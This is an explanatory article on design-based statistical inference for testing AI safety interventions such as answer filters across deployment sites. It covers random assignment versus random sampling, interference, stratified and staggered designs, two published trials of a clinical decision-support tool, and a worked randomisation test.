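# Comparing AI safety interventions across deployment sites with randomisation tests when the evaluation prompts are not a random sample

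## Random assignment and random sampling are two different things

Organisations that deploy AI systems keep adding safety measures to them, such as a filter that screens answers, a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text), or a retrained version of the model. To test whether a measure reduces the rate of unsafe outputs, an organisation can run an experiment in which only some cases get it. The statistical theory of these experiments, which developed around agricultural field trials in the 1920s, relies on chance, and chance can enter in two ways. Random assignment uses chance to decide which cases get the measure, while random sampling uses it to decide which cases are in the experiment. Introductory courses tend not to separate the two clearly. Tests of AI systems often have random assignment without random sampling, because the test prompts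 are whichever ones were available.

Suppose a company runs the same assistant on a clinic's patient line, a bank's help page and a city council's enquiry desk. It has built a safety filter that reads each draft answer and blocks or rewrites the dangerous ones, and it wants to know whether the filter works before switching it on everywhere. It takes its test prompts from incident reports, where staff and users have logged conversations that went wrong. It then randomly assigns half of each site's prompts to the assistant with the filter and the other half to the assistant without it. Reviewers who do not know which version produced an answer mark each one safe or unsafe.

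The filter is the *intervention*, which here means any safety measure under test, including a new model version. The *control* is the assistant without the filter or, when testing a new model, the old version. A *site* is one place of deployment, with its own users and prompts, so the company has three. A *unit* is whatever is randomly assigned to the intervention or the control. In this test it is a single response to a single prompt, but it could be a conversation, a user, a staff member or a whole site. The units that get the filter form one *arm* of the experiment, and those that get the control form the other.

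Before the draw, each unit has two *potential outcomes*, the result it would give with the filter and the result it would give without it. The result of unit $i$ is $Y_i(1)$ under the intervention and $Y_i(0)$ under the control. Each result is coded 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. Here are four invented prompts from the clinic with both potential outcomes shown, although nobody at the company could know both.

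| Prompt | Without filter, $Y_i(0)$ | With filter, $Y_i(1)$ | Effect | Arm drawn | Outcome observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping tablets after wine | 1 | 0 | −1 | filter | 0 |
| Adult painkiller for a small child | 1 | 1 | 0 | control | 1 |
| Chest pain, wait until Monday? | 0 | 0 | 0 | filter | 0 |
| Stopping insulin during a fast | 1 | 0 | −1 | control | 1 |

The filter prevents two unsafe answers out of four, an average effect of −0.5. The company sees only the last two columns, where no filtered answer is unsafe and both unfiltered ones are. That is a difference of −1, so this particular draw overstates the filter's effect. Running the same prompt again would not reliably fill in the missing entry, because a language model can answer differently on each run, and designs that put every prompt through both versions raise separate questions.

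### Two lotteries

*Random assignment* uses chance to decide which units get the intervention. *Random sampling* uses chance, with known probabilities, to decide which prompts or sites enter the study. The company randomly assigned the intervention but did not randomly sample prompts or sites. Its prompts came from people who chose to file a report, and its sites are its existing customers. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) quotes Kerwin, who contrasts uncertainty about which sample was drawn from a population with uncertainty about which units in that sample got the treatment.

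An experimenter can hold either lottery without the other, which makes four combinations.

| | Filter assigned at random | Filter not assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts drawn at random** | The effect on the tested prompts, and on the whole collection behind the draw | Rates of unsafe output across the collection as it stands; a gap between filtered and unfiltered answers may have other causes |
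| **Prompts not drawn at random** | The effect on the tested prompts; anything wider needs further assumptions | Nothing on the strength of chance alone |

To be in the top left cell, the company would have to draw prompts at random from, say, last month's complete logs, giving each a known chance of selection, and then randomly assign the filter. Its actual test belongs in the bottom left cell, as does the experiment that Lang (2015) starts from in *A Closer Look at Testing the “No-Treatment-Effect” Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment*. The experimenters randomly assigned 64 student volunteers at the University of Utah to use a driving simulator, 32 with a cell phone and 32 without, and timed how fast they braked. The students were not a random sample of drivers from Utah or anywhere else. For inference about the units in the experiment, Lang requires that the experimenter know the probability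 of every possible assignment, that each unit could have been assigned to either arm, and that the assignment not depend on the potential outcomes. Assigning units with a random number generator meets all three requirements.

A thought experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher illustrates random sampling without random assignment. It compares the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen, assuming that both groups are random samples of their nations. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2020) contrasts it with Fisher's experiments that used real assignment. The comparison can show that the two populations differ, but it cannot identify the cause, because nationality was not randomly assigned. The company would have the same problem if it drew a random sample from its logs when the clinic had bought the filter and the bank had not. The clinic may have bought it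 because its patients ask the riskiest questions, in which case the filtered answers could look worse than the unfiltered ones even if the filter works well.

Without random assignment or random sampling, the company might switch the filter on at every site at once and rerun the prompts from its incident reports. Those prompts were reported because they got a bad answer, and some will get a safe one on a second run even if the filter has no effect.

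### Two effects

The company may be tempted to measure one average and act on another, so the two need separate names. The *tested-prompt effect* is the average effect on the $n$ units actually in the study:

$$\tau_{\text{tested}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\{Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\}.$$

The *target effect* is the average over the prompts and sites about which the company has to decide, for instance the $N$ prompts that users will send to all three sites next year:

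$$\tau_{\text{target}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\{Y_j(1)-Y_j(0)\}.$$

A negative value means fewer unsafe answers. The tested-prompt effect and the target effect can differ greatly even when both are correct. Suppose the tested-prompt effect over all the incident prompts is −0.5, one ordinary prompt in a hundred resembles them, and the filter makes no difference to the other ninety-nine. Then the target effect is −0.005, or one fewer unsafe answer per 200 ordinary prompts.

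*Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference* (Ding, Li and Miratrix, 2017) works out how the two averages relate when the sampling is random. It treats the tested units as independent draws from a target distribution. Over repeated draws, the tested effect averages to the target effect and varies around it with variance $V_\tau/n$, where $V_\tau$ is the variance of the individual effects and $n$ is the number of units tested. Testing more prompts therefore tends to bring the two averages closer together. Collecting more incident reports doesn't guarantee this, because they are not a random sample.

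### Two sources of probability

*Design-based inference* takes its probabilities only from an actual chance procedure, here the assignment. The potential outcomes are fixed numbers, most of them unobserved, and only the assignment could have been different. For the four clinic prompts there are six ways to pick two for the filter. The difference between the arms would be −1 in two of them, −0.5 in two and 0 in two. The average of the six is −0.5, exactly the tested-prompt effect, although four of the six assignments give a different value. Jerzy Neyman set out this approach in 1923 for trials of crop varieties, in a Polish paper that appeared in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Neyman imagined one urn for each variety, holding a ball for every plot with the "unknown potential yield" of that variety on that plot. Drawing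 a ball removes the balls for the same plot from all the other urns, because a plot can grow only one variety.

From the urns Neyman derived how far the observed difference strays from the true one. In modern notation, with $n_1$ units under the intervention and $n_0$ under the control, the variance of the difference $\hat\tau$ over all possible assignments is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau)=\frac{v_0}{n_0}+\frac{v_1}{n_1}-\frac{v_{\text{effect}}}{n},$$

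where $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the variances of the two columns of potential outcomes and $v_{\text{effect}}$ is the variance of the unit effects, each with divisor $n-1$. The clinic prompts give 0.125 + 0.125 − 0.083, or about 0.167, which is also what one gets by working out the spread of the six differences directly. The last term is the awkward one. It depends on how the two potential outcomes go together within a unit, and nobody ever sees both. Splawa-Neyman advised experimenters to assume that the two varieties respond in perfect step from plot to plot, and accepted that the resulting standard deviation may be too large. Current practice is usually to drop the term, which for the clinic gives 0.25 and errs on the same side.

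Neyman's urns were a mathematical model, and in 1923 nobody was randomising plots because of them. According to Fienberg and Tanur (1996), in *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, neither Neyman nor Fisher wrote that year about carrying out a randomisation. By 1925 Fisher, then at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England, was insisting on it. He argued that a test of significance is valid if the experimenter assigns treatments to plots wholly at random, and that nobody can take its validity for granted under a prearranged system. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, set out the principles at greater length. In a later note to that paper, he recalled that experimenters had been confusing the aim of making a trial more precise with the aim of getting a valid estimate of its error. Rothamsted's director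 thought randomisation impossible in practice, but let Fisher try it on the station's fields. Neyman later credited Fisher with recognising that an experiment without randomisation has little value, however the results are analysed.

*Model-based inference* takes its probabilities from an assumed distribution of outcomes, prompts or sites. It also owes a great deal to Fisher. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) described the statistician's job as reducing data to a few numbers by constructing a "hypothetical infinite population" and regarding the data as a random sample from it. He saw no falsehood in this, because any set of independent measurements is a random sample of what the same causal conditions would go on producing. The practical question is then "Of what population is this a random sample?" The incident prompts can be regarded as a sample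 of the prompts that users would go on reporting if the same assistant, users and complaint form continued for ever. But that population contains only complaints, and the company has to make a decision about its traffic.

Neyman raised a related objection to agricultural writers of his day, who treated yields from different plots as independent measurements of one true yield and then checked whether the yields followed the bell curve. He pointed out that measurements can pass this check without being independent. Lang makes a similar point about samples. The model-based tests he compares require the selection of units to be unrelated to their outcomes, and convenience samples often fail this requirement because people pick units by features related to the outcome. Incident reports are an especially clear example, since their prompts are picked because of the outcome.

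### Samples that nobody drew

The same problem arises in psychology. Edgington (1966), in *Statistical Inference and Nonrandom Samples*, noted that psychological experiments rarely meet the assumption of random sampling that conventional tests are generally believed to require. Edgington justified testing anyway on the grounds that random assignment permits statistical inference about the people in the experiment. Inferences about anyone else are "nonstatistical" and rest on logical considerations. *The population model and the randomisation model of statistical inference* (2025) still describes random sampling as "exceedingly rare" in the social sciences, where random assignment is common. It also calls the habit of treating data as random samples from a population mostly a fiction.

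Ernst (2009), in *Teaching Inference for Randomized Experiments*, observed that nearly all introductory textbooks justify inference by random sampling and then apply it to randomised experiments, at most remarking that randomisation lets us view the groups as random samples. He thought a good student should ask why. Part of his answer is that tests based on random sampling and tests based on random assignment often give nearly the same result. In one of his examples, a researcher buried ten strips of polyester, then dug up five at random after two weeks and the other five after sixteen. A t-test, which assumes that the strips are random samples from two normal populations, gives a probability of 0.1857 for a result at least this strong if burial time made no difference. A randomisation test, which goes through all 252 ways of splitting the strips into two groups of five, gives 0.1865. The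 match gets worse as outliers get more extreme.

The company could interpret the same number as a result about its incident prompts or about a population of prompts that it never sampled. The choice affects which standard errors it can use. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan, 2025) shows that the usual standard error works for both interpretations when the units are random draws from the population, but that sharper design-based standard errors, which use what the data reveal about $v_{\text{effect}}$, are generally too small for the population interpretation.

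The company may want to conclude from its test that the filter changed at least one answer, that it lowered the unsafe rate on the tested prompts by a certain amount, that it had a larger effect at the clinic than at the bank, and that it will protect next year's users. Which of these conclusions require randomly sampled prompts, and which require only that the filter was randomly assigned?

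## Choosing what to randomise at each site

The company first has to decide what it will assign at random. When it replays incident prompts offline, a single response is the obvious unit. In a live test, it could assign the filter to responses, conversations, users, the staff who work with the assistant, or entire sites. Choosing smaller units gives the company more of them to randomise, but larger units make it less likely that the filter in one arm affects what happens in the other.

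Statisticians call that kind of leak *interference*, meaning that one unit's outcome depends on another unit's arm. The table of clinic prompts in the previous section had two columns of potential outcomes, which is enough only if each answer depends on its own arm alone. With interference, the four prompts might need a column for each of the six possible assignments, and the difference between the arms would no longer estimate what happens when the company switches the filter on for everyone. A test of the sharp null hypothesis (that the intervention changes no unit's outcome) is still valid, because under that hypothesis the filter has no effect that could leak between units. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, advise experimenters to match the unit of randomisation to the pattern of interference.

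Here is what the company's three sites might handle in a month, with invented figures.

| Unit | Number | How one unit's arm can affect another's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 30,000 | Later answers build on earlier ones |
| Conversation | 6,000 | Users carry what they learned into the next conversation |
| User | 1,500 | Users swap advice, and both arms may feed the same training logs |
| Staff member | 24 | Colleagues talk and take over each other's cases |
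| Site | 3 | Sites may share staff, customers and training logs |

### Single responses

Assigning every response separately works well when each prompt stands alone. In a live conversation, a filter that replaces the first answer with a warning may change the user's next message, and therefore the second answer, even if the second answer is in the control arm. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) recommends randomising single messages when the research question is about a message, such as an uncivil one. The estimate then applies only to the points in a conversation where the researcher intervened. For the company, it would be the effect of filtering one answer in conversations where the filter had been randomly switched on or off for each earlier answer, which will not happen to any user after the launch.

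The company can learn more from each prompt by having both versions answer it. The assistant with the filter and the one without it (or the old and new models) each write an answer, a coin flip decides which one the user sees, and the company logs both. Reviewers can then mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The coin flip matters for outcomes that depend on the user, such as whether a patient takes the sleeping tablets, because the user reacts to only one answer.

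Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, call each such draw a "micro experiment". In their main example, a language model writes two loan pitches tailored to the same person, and one is sent at random. The person then approves the loan or turns it down. Suppose the model tends to write guilt appeals for people who are susceptible to guilt. Comparing everyone who got a guilt appeal with everyone who didn't would confuse the effect of the pitch with differences between the people. The unsent pitch shows who could have received either kind, so the comparison can be limited to people for whom only chance decided which they got. This requires a second answer for every prompt, which adds to the cost of running the model.

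In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) also obtained two versions of each patient's care plan, at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan, received feedback from a language model, and could then revise it. Physicians on site, who saw and treated the same patients, assessed the unassisted and assisted plans in a randomised comparison without knowing which was which. However, comparing the plans can't show what would have happened to patients treated under one or the other.

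### Conversations and users

If the company randomises whole conversations, any effect of one answer on the next stays within the unit. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared versions of a software agent, a program that carries out coding tasks on request. It assigned each new conversation a version at random and kept that version if the user came back later, but the same user could get different versions in different conversations. This is a weakness when testing a safety filter, because a user whose question is blocked can ask it again in a new conversation, which about half the time has no filter. The unsafe answer then counts against the control arm, so the filter looks better than it is.

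Assigning users closes this gap, and 1,500 is still a large number of units. The remaining problem is mostly interference through data, if the system learns from its own logs. Training both arms' models on one pooled log is standard practice in online advertising, according to *BAFF* (2026). Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, describe a field experiment on a large recommendation system in which the intervention promoted recently published content. People in the control arm also started to consume more of it, because both algorithms were learning from the same data. The experimenters had assigned whole countries to limit influence between friends, but these larger units did not prevent interference through the shared data. Brennan (2023) calls this "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

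Shared data can even make the worse version win. Li and colleagues measure an algorithm by its *regret*, the total it loses over $T$ rounds compared with always making the best choice. A greedy algorithm always picks whatever has the best average so far. On its own it can get stuck on a poor option, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$. An algorithm that keeps trying other options can hold its regret to about $\log T$. When the two share data, the greedy one gets the results of those trials without incurring the losses, and its regret stays below a constant however long the test runs. It therefore wins the experiment, even though it would do far worse than the other algorithm if each ran alone. The comparison still ranks the two correctly if the worse algorithm is worse because it experiments too much.

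The company could run into this when comparing two filters that retrain every week on all flagged answers. One might let borderline answers through so that reviewers can label them, while the other blocks anything that has looked risky before. The second would benefit from labels that the first obtained by letting some unsafe answers through, and would lose that benefit once the first was removed. The company can prevent this by freezing both filters during the test. If it can't, it can keep separate logs, but each filter then has less data to learn from and the engineers have two systems to maintain. Li and colleagues also propose giving the apparent winner more traffic in stages and distrusting the comparison if overall performance gets worse.

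### Staff members

Some safety measures work through people, such as a warning that a nurse reads before sending an answer. If the company randomises which answers carry a warning, every nurse will see warnings on about half of them, and what nurses learn from those warnings will affect how they handle the other half.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, work out how large the resulting error can be. In one of their models, people make yes-or-no decisions with a tool that is right with probability $\mu$, and they follow it more readily the more they have used it. Let $\beta$ be the most that this habit can add to the probability of agreeing with the tool, and $p$ the share of decisions that get the tool. In a long trial, randomising single decisions misses the effect of a full roll-out by

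$$-(1-p)(2\mu-1)\beta.$$

With a tool that is right 90% of the time, half of the decisions assisted and $\beta=0.2$, that is $-0.5\times0.8\times0.2=-0.08$. The trial understates the gain in correct decisions by eight percentage points because everyone in it gets only half the practice they would get after the launch. If people instead grow tired of alerts and start to ignore them, the trial overstates the gain.

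Assigning each person to one arm for the whole trial avoids this. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and found that 189 randomised decision-makers, 52 randomised single decisions and 11 randomised groups of decision-makers. Among the trials that randomised decision-makers, 124 kept each person in one arm throughout and 65 had people switch between arms. Only 51 of the 274 trials examined whether the effect changed with repeated use. The drawback of keeping each person in one arm is that the company then has only 24 units, however many answers those 24 people send.

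### A separate draw at each site

Suppose eight of the 24 staff work at each of the three sites. If the company draws 12 of the 24 without regard to site, it may put seven of the clinic's eight nurses in the filter arm, and the clinic's riskier questions will then make the filter look worse. It can prevent this by drawing four of the eight staff separately at each site. There are 70 ways to do that at one site and 70 × 70 × 70 = 343,000 ways at all three, which is still plenty of assignments. An unrestricted draw has 2,704,156 possible outcomes, but only about one in eight is balanced at every site. Drawing separately also gives the company a comparison at each site, which it needs if it wants to know whether the filter does more at the clinic than at the bank.

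Experimenters call this *stratified* randomisation. They often combine it with *blocks*, short runs of units in which each arm gets a fixed share, so that the arms stay balanced as people join. Kelly and colleagues recommend blocks within strata for studies with fewer than 500 participants.

### Two studies of AI Consult

Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a safety measure of this kind twice. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's entries in the patient's record to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checks them for possible mistakes. The tool then shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician decides what to do about it. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree.

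Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the second test, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to the decision support tool and 51 to the same record system without it. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer could not realistically use the tool for only some patients without carrying something over to the others. The trial's statistician used blocks of four, six or eight officers, and the paper does not mention a separate draw for each clinic.

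The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the intervention arm and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control arm. A mixed-effects logistic regression, which models the odds of failure while allowing for differences between officers and between clinics, gave an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore compatible with both a sizeable reduction and a slight increase in the odds of failure.

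The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted ratio slightly favours the tool. A likely reason is that the share of patients seen by control officers varied widely between clinics. Control officers saw 24 of the 353 patients at the Kawangware clinic and 585 of the 675 at Pipeline. If some clinics have more treatment failures than others, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. Randomising officers separately within each clinic would have reduced this problem but not removed it, since officers also differ in how many patients they see.

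The number of officers also matters, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes. The planners assumed that this would inflate the variance by a factor of 1.5, so 9,000 patients would provide about as much information as 6,000 independent ones. They sized the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

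The officers' documented work clearly improved. In a review of 2,000 consultations, physicians were more likely to judge the diagnosis appropriate in the AI arm (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the same was true of the treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34) and the completeness of the notes (1.68, 1.24 to 2.27). Some of this may reflect better writing rather than better care, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. The trial found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever got antibiotics correctly. The panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those cases.

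The earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Although it is described as a quality improvement study, Penda assigned the tool at random to half of the clinicians at each clinic, which a footnote describes as equivalent to stratifying by clinic with blocks of two. Some clinicians left before the roll-out began, so the analysis compares 57 with the tool and 49 without.

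The two studies' results are more alike than their headlines suggest. The 16% comes from 108 physicians' ratings of written records, and records also improved in the 2026 trial. When Penda phoned patients in the 2025 study, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference well within chance. The interventions also differed somewhat. In 2025 Penda coached clinicians, appointed champions at each clinic and told clinicians how their handling of red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The 2026 trial added no incentives to use the tool. OpenAI funded the 2025 study and took part in its analysis, while the Gates Foundation funded the 2026 trial.

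Interference between the arms probably made the tool look weaker in both studies. Officers in the two arms worked in the same buildings and could talk. In the 2026 trial, 306 patients saw officers from both arms, and a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to the tool. Learning may also have affected the results. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in the AI group that triggered an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered alerts. That study ended on 18 April 2025 and the next trial began enrolling on 22 April, so randomising the officers again would have put some who had just used the tool for eleven weeks into the control arm.

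Neither study drew its patients at random from a wider population. People came to a clinic because they were ill, and joined the study if they were eligible and consented. The 2026 trial also left out anyone who needed emergency stabilisation. The random assignment supports a conclusion about these officers and the patients they saw. Korom and colleagues did draw a random sample of 5,666 visits for the physicians to rate, but they drew it from the study's own records, so it doesn't support conclusions about patients elsewhere.

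### Whole sites

When colleagues talk a lot, or when the software allows only one setting per site, the company may have to assign whole sites. It then has very few units, which limits what any test can show.

If three of six sites are chosen at random to receive the filter, there are 20 possible choices. The most favourable result is that the three filtered sites turn out to be the safest, and a filter that did nothing would produce that result in one draw out of 20. The one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the filter changed nothing, therefore can't go below 0.05. Collecting more conversations at each site makes the site averages more precise but doesn't lower this limit.

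| Design | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three sites, one gets the filter | 3 | 0.333 |
| Six sites, split 3/3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Eight sites, split 4/4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| Eight sites in four matched pairs | 16 | 0.0625 |

In a matched-pair design, the company pairs similar sites, such as two clinics of the same size, and flips a coin within each pair to decide which site gets the intervention. Pairing reduces noise in the comparison, but with four pairs the coin flips have only 16 possible outcomes, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.063, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. A fifth pair would lower the smallest possible p-value to 1/32, or about 0.031.

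### Staggered roll-out in random order

An organisation that intends to give every site the filter can randomise the order. Each site turns the filter on at a randomly drawn date and keeps it on. Between the first and last of these dates, the organisation can compare sites that have the filter with sites still waiting for it. If it compared each site only with its own past, it would attribute to the filter the effects of anything else that changed, such as a model update or the start of the flu season.

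Randomising the order in which sites switch on the filter also creates more possible assignments. Four sites that switch on one at a time have 24 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.042. Six sites have 720 orders. The company's three sites have only six, so their smallest possible p-value is 0.167, which is better than 0.333 but still useless on its own. Switching the filter on and off at random from day to day would create many more units to randomise. However, Li and colleagues warn about carry-over in designs of this type: a customer may see a product recommended under one algorithm and buy it under the other. Similarly, a patient may act today on yesterday's unfiltered answer.

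Staggering also works for staff, and it can measure learning that a simple two-arm comparison misses. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "double wedge", in which some people always have the tool, some never do, some receive it at a random date and some lose it at a random date. Comparing people who have just received the tool with people who never had it gives the immediate effect, and comparing long-time users with new ones gives the effect of habit. People who have just lost the tool show whether using it has made them better or worse at working without it.

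Filling all these groups takes many people. In simulations of growing reliance on the tool, the double wedge needed at least about 175 decision-makers to have a smaller typical error than randomising single decisions when $\beta$ was 0.2, and at least about 3,700 when it was 0.05. The company has 24, and for trials with so few people Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering the simpler design, in which each person stays in one arm throughout.

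## How to run a randomisation test within sites

Suppose the company settles on an offline test with a separate draw at each site. It replays ten recorded conversations per site, so no user can carry anything from one conversation to the next, and a random number generator picks five of the ten for the filter. Reviewers mark a conversation unsafe if any answer in it is dangerous. None of the 15 filtered conversations is unsafe. Among the unfiltered ones, four of five are unsafe at the clinic, two of five at the bank and none at the city council. The filter may have made the difference, or those six conversations may have been bound to go wrong with or without it, and the draw happened to put them all in the control arm. A randomisation test calculates how often the draw would do that.

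*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025) opens with the best-known test of this kind. A colleague of Fisher's claimed they could tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared four cups each way and presented all eight in random order. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone who was guessing would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70, or 0.014. Getting three of the four "milk first" cups right is much weaker evidence of the ability, because someone who was guessing would do at least that well with probability 17/70, or 0.24 (Hemerik and Goeman).

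### The procedure

For the filter, the test has five steps.

1. State the sharp null hypothesis that the filter changes the outcome of no conversation, so $Y_i(1)=Y_i(0)$ for all 30.
2. Fill in the missing outcomes. Under this hypothesis, a conversation that was safe with the filter would also have been safe without it, and one that was unsafe without the filter would have been unsafe with it.
3. Choose a statistic, preferably before seeing any outcomes. The company takes the unsafe rate with the filter minus the rate without it at each site, and averages the three differences. This gives (−0.8 − 0.4 + 0)/3 = −0.40.
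4. List the assignments that the design allowed. There are 252 ways to choose five conversations out of ten, so the three sites together have 252³ = 16,003,008. This list is the *reference set*.
5. Recalculate the statistic for every assignment on the list, using the outcomes from step 2. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a result at least as favourable to the filter as the observed one.

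*Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (Wu and Ding, 2018) describes the same procedure for experiments with any number of arms. If treatments were randomised separately within each stratum, the test re-randomises them within each stratum too.

In this example, we can count the relevant assignments without listing all 16 million. The observed result is the most favourable one possible, because all six unsafe conversations are in the control arm. To match it, the clinic's control arm must contain its four unsafe conversations and one of its six safe ones, which can happen in six ways. The bank's control arm must contain its two unsafe conversations and three of its eight safe ones, which can happen in 56 ways.

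| Site | Unsafe, control | Unsafe, filter | Draws that put every unsafe conversation in control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 252 | 0.024 |
| Bank | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 56 of 252 | 0.222 |
| Council | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 252 of 252 | 1 |

The three draws were independent, so the shares multiply:

$$p=\frac{6}{252}\times\frac{56}{252}\times\frac{252}{252}=0.0053.$$

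This is a one-sided p-value, which is appropriate if the company decided in advance to look only for a reduction. Counting equally large differences in either direction doubles it to 0.011. At a single site, the calculation is the same as Fisher's exact test for a two-by-two table, as *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (2015) explains.

When the list is too long to go through and there is no shortcut, the company can draw assignments from it at random. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the test stays valid if the observed assignment counts as one of the draws. With $B$ further draws, of which $b$ are at least as favourable as the observed one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. With 9,999 further draws, the company would expect $b$ to be about 53. If the company left out the observed assignment, it could get a p-value of zero, which is never justified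 in a randomisation test.

The council contributes a factor of 1, which is no evidence. It had no unsafe conversations in either arm, so every draw gives the same difference. A site with only a few unsafe conversations contributes little evidence. With five conversations per arm, the smallest factor a site can contribute is 0.5 if it has one unsafe conversation in total, 0.22 if it has two and 0.083 if it has three.

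Rare harms are difficult to test because the company needs many conversations to find enough unsafe ones. In a large test with equal arms, if the filter has no effect, each unsafe conversation is about equally likely to land in either arm, so the probability that all $u$ of them land in the control arm is roughly $1/2^u$. This probability falls below 0.05 only when there are at least five unsafe conversations. If one ordinary conversation in a hundred goes wrong, the company needs about 500 unfiltered conversations to expect five unsafe ones, and another 500 filtered ones for comparison, even if the filter is perfect. It needs far fewer if it uses conversations from incident reports.

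### Why the error rate is controlled

The proof that the test works takes a few lines. Let the design allow $R$ assignments, all equally likely. Write $w$ for the assignment drawn, $Y$ for the list of observed outcomes and $T(w,Y)$ for the statistic, with smaller values more favourable to the filter. Under the sharp null hypothesis, $Y$ would have been the same whatever the draw, so $T$ changes only with $w$. The p-value is

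$$p(w)=\frac{\text{number of allowed } w' \text{ with } T(w',Y)\le T(w,Y)}{R}.$$

Suppose the company reports an effect when $p(w)\le\alpha$, for a threshold $\alpha$ such as 0.05. Let $w^*$ be the least favourable assignment that meets this condition. All the others that meet it are at least as favourable, so the count in $p(w^*)$ includes them all. Since $p(w^*)\le\alpha$, there are at most $\alpha R$ of these assignments. The draw picks each assignment with probability $1/R$, so it picks one of these with probability at most $\alpha$. If the filter changes nothing and $\alpha=0.05$, the company will therefore wrongly report an effect at most 5% of the time.

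The company's test doesn't need random sampling, because the random number generator gives each assignment probability $1/R$. In Fisher's comparison of English and French heights, by contrast, every way of dividing the 200 heights into two groups is equally likely only if all the heights are independent draws from one population. The proof for the company's test takes the 30 conversations as a fixed list. It works for any list that was final before the draw, even one chosen to make the assistant look bad.

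### The reference set has to match the draw

The correct p-value is 0.0053, which counts only assignments that draw five conversations at each site, as the company did. Pooling the 30 conversations and calculating how often 15 drawn without regard to site would include all six unsafe ones gives 0.0084. But most of the 155 million assignments in that calculation could not have happened. For example, some put nine of the clinic's ten conversations in the control arm.

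Pooling did little harm here, and it erred on the side of caution. It can do much more harm when the share of conversations filtered differs between sites. Suppose all ten conversations at the clinic are unsafe, all ten at the council are safe, and the filter does nothing. The clinic agrees to filter two of its conversations, and the council agrees to filter eight. Then two of the ten filtered conversations are unsafe, as are eight of the ten unfiltered ones. A pooled test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.012 on every possible draw, so the company would always report an effect that doesn't exist. Redrawing within sites gives a p-value of 1.

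Dobler (2019), in *Randomized Empirical Processes by Algebraic Groups, and Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses*, warns that a test is usually not exact if its redrawing does not mirror the physical randomisation. Sävje (2021), in *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness*, argues that randomisation helps only investigators who know, or can reconstruct, how the assignment was made. The company should therefore keep the code that made the draw with the results. The next section covers good reasons to choose a reference set narrower than the full list of allowed assignments.

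### When the model's answers are themselves random

Potential outcomes can be treated as fixed numbers even though a language model's answers vary from run to run, as long as each outcome includes the randomness of the run. A *seed* is the number that starts the model's random choices. $Y_i(0)$ is the result that conversation $i$ would give without the filter on the seed it would get, and $Y_i(1)$ is the result with the filter. Both are fixed before the random assignment. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) describes randomisation tests in general as conditioning on the potential outcomes, including any natural randomness in them, and taking their probabilities from the experimenter's random assignment.

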